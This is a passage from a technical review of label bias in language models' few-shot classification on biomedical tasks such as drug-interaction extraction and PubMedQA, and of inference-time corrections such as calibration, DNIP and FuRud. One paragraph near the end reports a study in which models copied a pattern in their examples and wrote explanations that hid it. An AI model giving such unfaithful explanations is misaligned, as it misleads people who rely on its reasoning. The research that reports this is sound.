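| TREC | 6 | 35.9 | 60.0 | 73.4% | entity, 9.9% |
| RTE | 2 | 43.4 | 100.0 | 70.3% | false, 48.6% |
| DDI | 5 | 45.6 | 60.0 | 32.0% | none, 0.0% |
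| PubMedQA | 3 | 61.2 | 66.7 | 45.9% | maybe, 1.8% |

The two biomedical tasks, PubMedQA and DDI (drug interactions), ranked first and third of the seven for uneven recall, with film reviews second, but two tasks picked at random would both land in the top three one time in seven. The ranking also changed with five examples, when RTE was the most uneven task at 61.3, although that score varied widely between runs.

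SST-5 is an imperfect counterexample because its prompt doesn't list the possible answers, while the DDI and PubMedQA prompts do. The SST-5 prompt gives a review and then the word "Sentiment:", so a prompt with one example includes only one of the five labels. When Lin and colleagues included one example per class, COBias on SST-5 fell to 36.3, just below DDI's 39.7.

As a share of its highest possible value, COBias averages 53% on the general tasks and 84% on the biomedical ones, so the number of classes doesn't explain the gap.

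Class skew explains part of the difference in accuracy, but it can't directly explain the difference in COBias, which is calculated from each class's recall and so doesn't depend on how common the class is. If the five DDI classes were equally common, Llama-2-13B's accuracy would be 32.0% instead of 7.2%, not far below its 38.5% on SST-5 under the same weighting. Across all seven tasks, equal weighting reduces the accuracy gap between general and biomedical text from 39 points to 31.

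Skew can still affect recall through the prompt, since examples drawn at random from a skewed collection are skewed too. But strong label bias can occur without skew. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested twelve models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Falcon 3 families on general datasets in which every answer was equally common. One task was to decide whether a statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the digits 0, 1 and 2 as labels. Llama-3.1-8B never gave the digit for "contradicts", though that was the correct answer for a third of the items. The prompt had two examples for three classes, so at least one label had no example. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions usually spread their answers more evenly.

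Task difficulty is a more serious confound. The three tasks with a balanced accuracy below 50% also have the highest COBias, and one of them uses film reviews. Across all seven tasks, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.8, similar to what Reif and Schwartz found with other measures on a far larger set of tasks. This correlation is partly arithmetic, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little room for gaps between classes. A strong preference for one label can also make a task look hard. Seven tasks are too few to separate these effects from an effect of medical text.

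The prompt may affect label bias more than the domain does. Lin and You's confusion table for Llama-2-13B, which has a COBias of 17.9, came from a reworded prompt that listed the options after the sentence instead of before it. The usual prompt averaged 45.6. This 28-point difference is larger than the gap between the two domains, though the 17.9 comes from a single run and the solved example may have differed as well. Bhatt and Ivanova measured each model's average preference for each label, then tested whether an adjustment based on it also worked in other settings. The adjustment kept at least 80% of its benefit in 22% of moves to another dataset, and in only 10% of moves to another prompt or another model. If label bias is this specific to the setting, an average over two datasets with one prompt each is weak evidence about biomedical text in general.

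### A dominant null class

The null class is the likely source of the label bias on DDI, because it makes up most of the test set and Llama-2-13B almost never chose it when given one example.

Recall on DDI is as uneven among the four interaction types as it is across all five classes. Leaving out the null class raises the average COBias of the three runs from 45.6 to 49.4 for Llama-2-13B, and from 36.0 to 38.0 for Llama-2-70B. The models' neglect of the null class therefore explains the very low accuracy, but the swings between "effect" and "mechanism" must have another cause.

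Models also neglect the null class on general text. In *GPT-RE*, Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave a later version of GPT-3 up to 30 examples on four non-biomedical relation extraction datasets. They chose the examples at random but kept the labels fairly balanced. The table compares the GPT-3 model's micro-F1 with that of PURE, a small fine-tuned model.

| Dataset | Text | Null share | GPT-3 | PURE |
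|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | general sentences | 17% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| TACRED | news and web pages | 79% | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| SciERC | abstracts on artificial intelligence | 90% | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| ACE05 | news, broadcasts and online forums | 96% | 0.09 | 0.70 |

GPT-3 did worst on ACE05, which is largely everyday language, so its scores follow the share of null pairs more closely than the subject matter. Its lower scores where null pairs were common don't prove that it over-reported relations more often there, because the same bias lowers F1 far more when the null class is large. Ignoring confusion between relation types, a model that finds 70% of the true relations and wrongly reports a relation for 30% of the null pairs would have an F1 of 0.79 at SemEval's null share and 0.17 at ACE05's. PURE still scored about 0.70 on ACE05, so it must have wrongly reported relations for few null pairs.

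Choosing better examples largely solved the problem. On ACE05, choosing examples whose sentences resembled the new one lowered GPT-3's score to 0.06, while choosing them with a fine-tuned model that represents the relation between the two names raised it to 0.69. GPT-3 could evidently answer "null" when the prompt included closely matching null examples. But the model used to choose them was fine-tuned on about 121,000 labelled pairs, far more than few-shot prompting is supposed to need.

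Wan and colleagues also found that GPT-3 beat fine-tuned models on SemEval when there were fewer than about 650 training cases, whereas Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues had found the reverse on biomedical text. Wan and colleagues suggest that the domain and the share of null examples could both be responsible, but their data can't separate the two effects.

Models don't always neglect the fallback answer in medical tasks, as o1's low recall for drug interactions showed. *Smart Trial* (2025), a study of finding cancer trial participants through social media, used the labels "True", "False" and "Unknown". The models generally had high recall for "Unknown" and low recall for "True", and on the prostate cancer data they also had very low recall for "False".

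### "Maybe" and other undecided answers

With one in-context example, Llama-2-13B was biased towards "no" and away from "maybe" on PubMedQA. Its recall was 94% for "no" but 42% for "yes", although "yes" is the most common correct answer. Recall for "maybe" was 1.8%, or about one of the 55 "maybe" questions in the test set.

Llama-2-70B was much more accurate, at 74.5%, but it must have had nearly the same problem with "maybe". With three classes, COBias is always two-thirds of the difference between the highest and lowest recall. The model's COBias of 61.5 therefore means a difference of about 92 points, so one class had a recall of at most 8%. That class must have been "maybe", because "yes" and "no" are both so common that missing nearly all of either would have pushed accuracy below 74.5%.

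The low share of "maybe" questions in the test set can't cause this by itself, but it means that five random examples include no "maybe" question 56% of the time. COBias was 52.2 with five random examples and 20.9 with only three, one for each answer, which suggests that showing every label did more to even out the results than showing more cases. However, accuracy was 70.4% with the five examples and 52.3% with the three, which is slightly below the score for always answering "yes".

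General-text datasets also have labels like "maybe". On SST-5, the same model never correctly answered "okay", the middle of the five ratings. An undecided or middling answer seems hard to elicit in either domain.

Newer models still handle uncertainty in medicine poorly. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4. They took 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, and gave the models the studies behind each conclusion. A typical question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same under one treatment than under another. The models could also answer "uncertain effect", for when the reviewers analysed the data but couldn't reach a firm conclusion, or "insufficient data".

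DeepSeek V3, the best model, got 62% right, and every model did poorly when the correct answer was "uncertain effect". The prompt contained no solved examples, so a missing or unbalanced example can't explain this. A preference among label words could explain it, but so could poor judgment of evidence. To answer "uncertain effect", a model has to recognize that studies are small or badly designed, and Polzak and colleagues found that all the models gave too much weight to weak evidence. Accuracy was also higher when the reviewers were more confident in the findings. The test had no equivalent on general text, so it can't show whether models are less likely to express doubt about medicine than about other subjects.

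*MedREQAL* (2024) found large differences between models in their use of a similar label, "not enough information". It asked models to judge from memory whether medical claims were "supported", "refuted" or had "not enough information", and the last was the correct answer for most claims. Mixtral, an open model, tended to choose it and was usually right to do so, while GPT-4 did worse than several smaller models. Favouring "not enough information" helps on such a dataset but would hurt on one where most claims are settled. The models also confused this label with "refuted", perhaps because both are phrased negatively.

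### Misleading labels and unclear rules

The labels in DDI have everyday meanings that don't match the annotators' rules. Lin and You's prompts write out "int" as "Interaction", but in ordinary English all four types are interactions. A model given the word without a definition could reasonably apply it to a sentence about an effect or a mechanism.

GPT-3.5's errors only partly fit this explanation. A broad reading of the word "Interaction" could explain why the model gave that label to 31% of the pairs that belonged to the other three types. But it also gave the label to 2,003 of the 4,737 null pairs (42%). If the broad meaning were the main cause, true interactions should have received the label more often than non-interactions. The model seems more likely to have used "Interaction" as a vague default when no more specific label fitted.

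The same prompts call the null class "Negative", which could mean that the sentence reports no interaction, as the annotators intended, or that the interaction is harmful. This ambiguity may well make the models less likely to answer correctly, but it can't be the whole cause. With the reworded prompt, which kept the "Negative" label, Llama-2-13B correctly classified 37% of the null pairs. GPT-3 also underpredicted the null class in an earlier study that labelled it "none".

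Label names also affect performance on general text, and not always as a person would expect. In an experiment on hateful tweets, Fei and colleagues found that GPT-J, after correction for label bias, did worse with the labels "favor" and "against" than with the meaningless "X" and "Y".

Annotation rules can be unclear even when the label is a sensible word. Wan and colleagues attribute part of GPT-3's trouble with null pairs to a confusing definition of the null class. The two names in a null pair often do have a relation that isn't on the list, and GPT-3 then assigns one of the listed types. ChemProt's null class has the same problem because it includes relation types that are not scored, and the vague "association" label in BioREDirect causes a similar mismatch.

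Blurred boundaries seem to produce uneven recall outside medicine too. On the film reviews, Llama-2-13B had a recall of 82% for "good" but 11% for "great", and 72% for "bad" but 29% for "terrible". These labels are ordinary words, but the line between "good" and "great" is a matter of convention. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) examines vague boundaries and severe class imbalance together, in choosing articles for reviews of 15 drug topics. Because both problems occur in the same biomedical material, the study isn't designed to show how much each one matters or whether general text would be easier.

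### Specialist vocabulary

Specialist vocabulary is the only possible explanation specific to biomedical text, and it has the weakest direct evidence. Fei and colleagues found that domain-label bias was strongest in detection tasks and weakest in tasks about whether one statement follows from another. It is therefore a plausible risk on DDI, which resembles the detection tasks. PubMedQA is closer to the second kind, so vocabulary should bias it less, yet it was the most uneven of the seven tasks with one in-context example.

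Medical vocabulary can't explain the largest changes in COBias on these datasets. The PubMedQA test questions were the same when COBias was 61.2 as when it was 20.9, and only the examples in the prompt differed. Medical words could still make a model more sensitive to a poor prompt. GPT-2-XL is weak evidence against this, since it presumably knew the least about medicine and showed no gap between the domains. But it did so badly on nearly everything that a real gap could have gone unnoticed.

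### An experiment to separate domain from class skew

A clean test would compare biomedical and general datasets on the same task, such as relation extraction with four relation types and a null class. The datasets would need to be similarly difficult, judged by how often human annotators agree and how well a small fine-tuned model performs. Prompts, sentence lengths and the clarity of the label definitions would also have to match.

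Changing the mix of classes in the test set would leave recall unchanged, so the researcher has to change the mix in the prompt. With 20 examples, a balanced prompt would have four from each class. A skewed prompt would have 16 null examples and one of each relation type, which is close to the proportions in DDI. This gives four average COBias scores for each model:

| Text | Balanced prompt | Skewed prompt |
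|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | A | B |
| General | C | D |

$$\text{effect of domain} = \frac{(A - C) + (B - D)}{2} \qquad \text{effect of skew} = \frac{(B - A) + (D - C)}{2}$$

If B − D is much larger than A − C, skewed examples do more damage on biomedical text than on general text, and neither effect alone describes the problem. The researcher would also need to report recall and precision for each class, since a model that guesses at random has a COBias near zero.

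Sample size also matters. DDI's test set has 96 "int" pairs, so a recall of 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. Using 400 texts per class would halve that. Using several datasets from each domain matters even more, and each should be tested with many random sets of examples. A comparison with one dataset per domain would have the same weakness as the existing one, however many sentences each dataset contained.

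A second version could test the effect of vocabulary by rewriting biomedical sentences in everyday words while keeping their structure and correct labels. "Grepafloxacin may inhibit the metabolism of theobromine" might become "The lid may slow the cooling of the soup", with the drug labels redefined for ordinary objects. If recall became more even across classes, vocabulary would be a likely cause of the bias. If recall stayed low for the same classes, the labels, the prompt or the structure of the task would be more likely causes.

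## How do corrections applied at inference time work?

Most inference-time corrections rescale the label probabilities that a model has produced. A few change the examples in the prompt instead.

This section uses one hypothetical example to illustrate several of the methods. A DDI sentence mentions two drugs but reports no interaction, so the correct label is "none". The model assigns probabilities of 0.40 to "effect", 0.30 to "mechanism", 0.15 to "advice", 0.10 to "none" and 0.05 to "int", so it wrongly predicts "effect".

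### Dividing by a baseline

Three methods need no labelled data and share one formula. Each estimates a baseline b for every label, which is the probability the model gives that label for reasons unrelated to the text. It then divides by that baseline and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$q_j = \frac{p_j / b_j}{\sum_k p_k / b_k}$$

If the model gives "effect" a probability of 0.40 regardless of the text, a probability of 0.40 for a particular sentence is no evidence of an effect. The methods differ only in how they measure b.

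Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, replaces the text with a blank input such as "N/A" and uses the resulting label probabilities as the baseline. Domain-context calibration, from Fei and colleagues, uses random words from the dataset. It builds M nonsense texts, each as long as an average real one, and averages the label probabilities over them:

$$b_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(\text{label}_j \mid \text{random text}_m, \text{prompt})$$

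Fei and colleagues set M to 20. Batch calibration, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses real texts. In its simplest form, the baseline is the model's average prediction over a batch of unlabelled cases:

$$b_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(\text{label}_j \mid \text{real text}_m, \text{prompt})$$

The table applies all three to the example.

| | effect | mechanism | advice | none | int | Answer |
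|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | effect |
| Baseline from "N/A" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| After contextual calibration | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.11 | mechanism |
| Baseline from random DDI words | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 | |
| After domain-context calibration | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.11 | none |
| Baseline from a batch of DDI sentences | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.07 | |
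| After batch calibration | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 | mechanism |

In this example, words about drugs make the model less likely to answer "none", even when the words are in random order. The "N/A" baseline does not measure that effect. Compared with the random-word baseline, a probability of 0.10 for "none" is twice what the vocabulary alone would produce.

Fei and colleagues found that the choice of baseline strongly affected performance on three tweet datasets with strong domain-label bias. With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-J's macro-F1 was 51% without correction, 48% with contextual calibration and 64% with domain-context calibration. GPT-3 scored 47%, 50% and 62%. Contextual calibration lowered performance most when the prompt had no examples, reducing GPT-J's score from 56% to 31%. When the prompt described the task, it also lowered the score of a version of GPT-3 trained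 to follow instructions from 64% to 57%, while domain-context calibration raised it to 68%.

They then changed the baseline one step at a time to see where the gain came from. For GPT-J, a single random English word worked better than "N/A", and a string of random words as long as a typical text worked better still. Drawing the words from the dataset instead of from general English brought a further large gain. Across all 24 datasets, domain-context calibration improved GPT-J's macro-F1 by an average of 20%. To limit costs, they tested GPT-3 on only some of those datasets, where the average gain was 18%.

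### When one class really is more common

Batch calibration failed in the example because the sentences in a DDI batch are mostly null. The batch's average prediction is therefore close to the prediction for a single null sentence, and dividing by it removes real evidence along with the bias.

With two classes, "none" and "interaction", batch calibration amounts to replacing the usual cut-off of 0.50 with the batch's average probability of "none". Suppose a good model gives "none" an average probability of 0.90 on null sentences and 0.30 on real interactions. In an evenly split batch, the cut-off is 0.60, which does little harm. In a batch with DDI's proportions, 83% null, it rises to 0.80, and every null sentence with a probability between 0.50 and 0.80 becomes a false alarm. If the whole batch were null, the cut-off would be 0.90, and every sentence below it would count as an interaction,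 however good the model was.

Batch calibration may still help a model that underpredicts the common class. On DDI, Llama-2-13B gives the common class, "none", so little probability that even a flawed baseline shifts its answers in the right direction.

A balanced batch would avoid the problem, but building one from real texts requires labels. Wang and Liu (2025) proposed calibrating on synthetic data. In principle, a researcher could have a language model write equal numbers of sentences for each class and average over them. The correction would then depend on how closely the artificial sentences resemble real ones, which is a serious concern for biomedical text given the gap between artificial and real text in CondRelBench.

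### Labels of different lengths

The formulas so far treat each label as a single token, but many labels are longer. The probability of a longer label is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each of these is below 1, so long labels tend to get lower probabilities than short ones. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* calls this label length bias. On a dataset of questions sorted by topic, Llama-3.1-8B predicted short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

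Some researchers avoid the problem by scoring only the first token, but this can merge labels that start with the same word, such as "very positive" and "very negative". Others rename the classes with single words, which changes the task slightly and isn't possible for every set of labels.

Taking the nth root of the product of a label's token probabilities, where n is the number of tokens, puts labels of different lengths on the same scale. It also creates a new bias, because later tokens are often easy to predict from the first. Suppose "Business" has a probability of 0.05 and the rest of "Business & Finance" follows with near certainty. If the label has three tokens, its score is about 0.37, although the model gave the whole label a probability of only about 0.05.

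Normalised contextual calibration (NCC), the method that the study proposes, takes the root and then divides by a baseline from content-free inputs. Treating the baseline in the same way gives:

$$\text{score}(y) = \left(\frac{P(y \mid \text{text}, \text{prompt})}{P(y \mid \text{blank}, \text{prompt})}\right)^{1/n}$$

For a one-token label, this is the same ratio as in contextual calibration. Longer labels have tiny baselines, and dividing by them can produce enormous scores, so the root keeps the ratio from becoming extreme. The baseline is an average over five inputs: an empty string, a space, "N/A", a mask token and "Lorem ipsum".

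The researchers compared the methods on eight general datasets with five random examples per prompt. The table gives average macro-F1, in per cent.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 54.2 | 45.7 | 56.5 |
| Root only | 54.7 | 45.7 | 57.6 |
| Contextual calibration on whole labels | 15.4 | 15.6 | 24.1 |
| Normalised contextual calibration | 63.5 | 58.7 | 64.5 |

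Contextual calibration without the root performed very badly because it pushed the models towards the longest labels. NCC also made the models less sensitive to the choice of examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, it brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy, which is what calibration means in medicine.

NCC lowered macro-F1 on the two datasets closest to DDI in number of classes, although the average doesn't show this. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 83.8% to 78.0% on four news topics and from 42.3% to 38.2% on five film ratings. According to the researchers, the model needs no correction on these datasets because five examples are enough to show it all four or five labels. DDI may be an exception, because Llama-2-13B predicted "none" too rarely even with an example of every class. The losses are still a reason to test a correction on labelled cases before using it, even if the method itself doesn't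 require them.

### One weight per class

Methods that use labelled data measure the model's errors on an optimisation set and search for the correction that reduces them most. They therefore need no assumption about how an unbiased model would respond to a blank input.

DNIP, short for "debiasing as nonlinear integer programming", gives each class one weight. Lin and You restrict the weights to K evenly spaced values, 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1, and usually set K to 30. The prediction is the class with the largest product of weight and probability:

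$$\hat y = \arg\max_j \; w_j\, p_j$$

In the running example, DNIP might assign weights of 0.2 to "effect", 0.2 to "mechanism", 0.5 to "advice", 1 to "none" and 0.5 to "int". The products are 0.08, 0.06, 0.075, 0.10 and 0.025, so the answer becomes "none". Only the ratios between weights matter, so halving every weight would not change the answer.

The search looks for the weights that minimise a score with three parts:

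$$Z = \text{error rate} + \beta \times \text{COBias} - \tau \sum_j \text{PMI}_j$$

The first two parts reward accuracy and even recall. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information and compares how often the model correctly predicts a class with how often it would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}_j = \log\frac{\text{share of cases correctly predicted as } j}{\text{share predicted as } j \times \text{share truly } j} = \log\frac{\text{precision}_j}{\text{prevalence}_j}$$

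The second form shows that PMI increases with precision, which COBias does not measure. In the first section's confusion table for Llama-2-13B, for example, PMI for "int" is about −0.03, because predictions of "int" were right slightly less often than random guesses would be.

The constants β and τ set the balance between the three parts. Lin and You tuned them on held-out labelled cases, but in some experiments they fixed β at 2.7 and τ at 0.2. With those settings, leaving PMI aside, a one-point reduction in COBias would outweigh a 2.6-point loss of accuracy.

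Ordinary gradient-based training can't minimise this score. A small change in a weight usually changes no predictions at all, and then suddenly flips one. Lin and You therefore use simulated annealing, a search method modelled on the slow cooling of metal. It starts with a random set of weights and repeatedly changes the weight of one class. It keeps every change that lowers Z. If a change raises Z by ΔZ, it keeps it with probability

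$$e^{-\Delta Z / T}$$

where T is a "temperature" that falls by 5% after each round. Accepting some bad changes early on lets the search leave a mediocre solution that no single change would improve.

The starting temperature of 200,000 is strangely high for a score that changes by a few units at most. Lin and colleagues give the same starting value for a later method and say that every search finished within 150 rounds. After 150 rounds of 5% cooling, T would still be about 91, and the search would accept about 99% of changes that raised Z by 1, making it little more than a random search that records the best weights it finds. They also tuned the starting temperature for each task, so some searches may have cooled further.

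A random search could still find good weights because the search space is small. With K = 30, PubMedQA's three classes give only 27,000 combinations, few enough to try them all, while DDI has about 24 million.

### Curves instead of weights

A single weight scales a class's probability by the same factor whether that probability is 0.05 or 0.95. Lin and You (2024), in *Let the Fuzzy Rule Speak*, argue that different ranges need different corrections. Their method, FuRud, gives each class one of 19 functions, most of them shaped like a triangle:

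$$f(p) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p-a}{b-a} & a \le p \le b \\[2mm] \dfrac{c-p}{c-b} & b \le p \le c \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function is 0 up to a, rises to 1 at b and falls back to 0 at c. The 19 versions range from wide, gentle slopes to narrow, steep ones. One of them, "Don't Change", leaves the probability as it is.

In the running example, FuRud might give "effect" and "mechanism" a triangle from 0.50 to 1, which turns both 0.40 and 0.30 into 0. It might give "none" a triangle from 0 to 0.50 with its peak at 0.25, which turns 0.10 into 0.40. If "advice" and "int" stay at 0.15 and 0.05, the answer is "none".

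Simulated annealing chooses the functions here too. The score again includes the error rate and COBias, but it replaces PMI with a penalty for each class with recall below 50%.

Lin and You present FuRud as easy to interpret, since anyone can see which probability ranges it raises or lowers, but one of their examples suggests that its results can be hard to justify. Llama-2-13B gave a story about unemployment claims a probability of 0.42 for "world", 0.01 for "sports", 0.32 for "business" and 0.25 for "technology". The chosen functions changed "business" to 0.47 and the other three to 0, which made the answer correct. However, the triangular function for "business" returns 0 for any probability above 0.375. If the model had given the correct class a higher probability, with 0.38 for "business" and 0.41 for "world", all four functions would have returned 0. FuRud would then have fallen back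 on the original probabilities and wrongly chosen "world".

Some of the functions reverse the order of the probabilities. The simplest replaces p with 1 − p, so a class scores highest on the texts where the model gave it the lowest probability. When Lin and You allowed only this function and "Don't Change", average accuracy over their seven tasks still rose by 15%, but mainly because of DDI. This is probably because Llama-2-13B gives "none" very little probability on almost every DDI sentence. Reversing that probability would make nearly every prediction "none", which is enough for high accuracy on that dataset.

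DCS, the later method from Lin and colleagues, uses a search to select either a weight or a function for each class from 49 options (30 weights and 19 functions). The score is the same as for DNIP. The searches took between 5 and 97 seconds per task.

Most classes received a weight rather than a function. With Llama-2-13B and one in-context example per class, an average of 0.3 of the four news topics and 0.7 of the five film ratings received functions, compared with 2.3 of the five DDI classes. The null class in DDI, which the model had almost never predicted, received one in all three runs. Lin and colleagues conclude that the weakest classes need corrections that vary from text to text. They may be right, but a function can also raise a class's recall by reversing the model's ranking, so a class receiving a function doesn't prove that functions make better use of the model's evidence.

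### Is this more than moving a threshold?

Developers have long corrected uneven recall in ordinary classifiers by moving the threshold at which the program picks a class. Lin and You argue that their work is different because bias in an ordinary classifier comes from unequal numbers of training cases, while bias in a language model comes from the prompt and from pretraining.

That is a difference in the origin of the bias, but DNIP never uses the origin. It takes in only label probabilities and correct labels, and would work in exactly the same way on the output of any classifier. With two classes, its weights are a threshold:

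$$w_1 p_1 > w_2 p_2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_1 > \frac{w_2}{w_1 + w_2}$$

For example, the 68% cut-off that would have fixed GPT-3's classification of film reviews corresponds to weights of 0.32 for "positive" and 0.68 for "negative". With more than two classes, the weights set a cut-off between every pair of classes.

Contextual calibration has a classical counterpart as well. Statisticians who move a classifier to a population with a different mix of classes divide each probability by the old prevalence and multiply it by the new one, π:

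$$q_j \propto p_j \times \frac{\pi_j}{b_j}$$

Contextual calibration makes the same correction, but it uses the model's baseline instead of the old prevalence and sets all the new prevalences equal. Someone who knows that 83% of pairs are null could use that figure instead of equal prevalences, but a model that barely distinguishes the classes would then answer "none" almost every time.

DNIP is therefore new in its target, equal recall, and in how it searches for it. FuRud and DCS do go beyond thresholds, since a triangle can accept a class in the middle of its range and reject it at both ends. But this also lets more evidence for a class count against it.

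The comparisons in these papers would be more convincing if they included a plain threshold method tuned on the same labelled cases. Lin and You did compare DNIP with batch calibration, which uses no labels, and with a small neural network trained on the label probabilities for the same goal. DNIP did better than both. Gradient-based training can't use DNIP's score directly, so the network may have done badly because of how they trained it.

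The cause of the bias does affect how often a correction needs refitting. An ordinary classifier keeps the same bias until someone retrains it, but a language model's bias can change whenever someone edits the prompt. Bhatt and Ivanova found that a correction usually lost much of its benefit when they used it with another prompt, so a hospital that rewords its instructions would have to refit the weights.

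### Changing the examples instead

A user who can't adjust the probabilities can still choose the examples and their order. Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues, in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, tested two changes: giving every class the same number of examples, and putting the examples in a fixed order. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3.3-70B on four general datasets, repeating each test with ten sets of examples.

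The gains were clearest for tweets that express optimism, the rarest class in the most imbalanced dataset tested. These tweets made up 9% of the test set, and the table gives F1 for this class.

| Model | Random examples | Balanced, random order | Balanced, rarest class last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.568 | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.439 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.619 | 0.628 | 0.637 |

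Balancing the examples across classes produced most of the gain for the two smaller models, and ordering them added about a point. The largest model gained little from either. The researchers write that every balanced arrangement beat random examples for the rarest class, but with Llama-3.3-70B one balanced arrangement scored 0.616, slightly below random examples.

Example order made less difference on average across all classes and datasets. The best order overall cycled repeatedly through the classes from most common to rarest. With it, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.741, compared with 0.726 for a random order of the same examples, and the two larger models improved by less than a point.

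On DDI, this order could well make matters worse, because it would put "none", the class that Llama-2 neglected, first and "int" last. To help the neglected class through recency bias, "none" should come last. Nobody seems to have tested this.

A third option is to retrieve examples similar to each new text. The study of label length bias tested one version, in which the model sees the five most similar examples and writes a label freely. A second program then matches that label to the closest official one. This method averaged 53% for Llama-3.1-8B, about the same as random examples without correction and ten points below NCC. The matching step can add errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

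Retrieval also increases the computation that corrections require. A fixed prompt needs only one baseline, but retrieval changes the prompt for every text, so the baseline has to be recomputed each time. Domain-context calibration with 20 nonsense texts then takes 21 model calls per case instead of one.

### Data and access

| Method | Texts needed | Label probabilities | Extra calls to the model |
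|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | none | yes | one per blank input |
| Domain-context calibration | unlabelled | yes | 20 per prompt |
| Batch calibration | a batch of unlabelled cases | yes | none |
| Normalised contextual calibration | none | yes, for every token of every label | five blank inputs, each scored for every label |
| DNIP, FuRud, DCS | 10 to 10,000 labelled | yes | one per labelled case |
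| Balanced or reordered examples | a few labelled per class | no | none |
| Retrieved examples | a labelled collection to search | no | none |

Anyone who runs an open model can read all the label probabilities, but commercial services often provide fewer. According to the study of label length bias, interfaces such as OpenAI's typically returned only the 20 most likely tokens as of late 2025. The label most likely to be missing from that list is the one the model rarely predicts, which is also the label whose probability matters most for a correction. If it is missing, the user knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the 20th token.

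Methods that use labelled data also need enough cases to measure recall in every class. Lin and You tested DNIP on Llama-2-13B with optimisation sets of different sizes, and the table gives COBias after correction on three general tasks.

| Labelled cases | News topics | Film ratings | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uncorrected) | 28.3 | 53.1 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 14.3 | 41.7 | 29.6 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 30.4 | 18.5 |
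| 500 | 5.3 | 28.0 | 16.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 28.8 | 14.2 |
| All (5,179 to 9,500) | 6.3 | 18.7 | 14.2 |

On these tasks, 100 cases were enough for most of the improvement, but they may not be enough where some classes are rare. A hundred DDI pairs drawn at random would include only one or two "int" pairs, so the estimated recall for that class could be 0% or 100% by chance. Lin and You's full optimisation set for DDI had 9,500 cases.

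Such a large set defeats part of the purpose of in-context learning, because someone with 9,500 labelled drug pairs could fine-tune a small model instead. The labelled corrections make most sense for a team that has a few hundred cases and can't or doesn't want to train a model.

### When the model reasons before it answers

All the rescaling methods assume that the label probabilities reflect how the model weighs the classes. This is less true of a model that writes out its reasoning first. Any bias has already influenced the reasoning, which has usually determined the answer by the time the model reaches the label, so the chosen label may have a probability of 0.99.

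DNIP could do little to change such an answer. Its weights range from 1/30 to 1, so with two classes it can't change a prediction whose probability is above about 97%. A blank input may also stop working as a baseline. Given "N/A" instead of a sentence, a reasoning model might well answer "none" because there is no interaction to report. Contextual calibration would treat this sensible answer as a bias towards "none" and lower the probability of that label on real inputs.

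Repeated sampling offers a way around this. If a model outputs "effect" 14 times and "none" 6 times for the same question, their probabilities can be estimated as 0.70 and 0.30. But with only 20 answers, these estimates have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The method also needs 20 times as many answers, so fitting DNIP to 9,500 cases would take 190,000.

Lin and You doubt that reasoning removes the bias, so a correction may still be needed. They cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. When the correct answer to every example in the prompt was option A, the models tended to choose A for the new question too, and wrote explanations that justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36%. Those models are several generations old, and Lin and You tested their own corrections only on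 GPT-2-XL and Llama-2, which answered without reasoning. For a current reasoning model behind a commercial interface, the practical options are choosing better examples and paying for repeated answers.

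## What have these corrections achieved on biomedical tasks?

On DDI and PubMedQA, inference-time corrections made recall more even across classes and usually raised accuracy. But most of the accuracy gain on DDI came from answering "none" more often, and the corrected models assigned the correct type to fewer interactions than before. The results for DNIP, FuRud and DCS all come from one research group, which tested the methods on GPT-2-XL and Llama-2.

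### Accuracy and COBias

The table gives results, in per cent, for Llama-2-13B with one random example in the prompt. Each figure is the average of three runs with different examples, followed by the standard deviation. FuRud has two rows because the 2024 paper that introduced it (Lin and You) and the 2025 paper that compared it with DCS (Lin and colleagues) report different scores.

| Correction | DDI accuracy | DDI COBias | PubMedQA accuracy | PubMedQA COBias |
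|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 ± 0.9 | 45.6 ± 5.9 | 55.1 ± 2.9 | 61.2 ± 1.9 |
| Batch calibration | 14.4 ± 2.5 | 32.6 ± 7.6 | 55.5 ± 1.3 | 26.2 ± 3.2 |
| DNIP | 40.4 ± 6.0 | 7.5 ± 3.2 | 63.1 ± 14.0 | 41.1 ± 29.6 |
| FuRud, 2024 | 69.3 ± 6.3 | 36.8 ± 4.6 | 55.9 ± 5.4 | 24.0 ± 8.4 |
| FuRud, 2025 | 29.4 ± 17.0 | 11.8 ± 6.7 | 58.6 ± 4.1 | 27.2 ± 8.1 |
| DCS | 52.9 ± 18.3 | 16.4 ± 13.5 | 63.3 ± 12.2 | 35.2 ± 22.3 |
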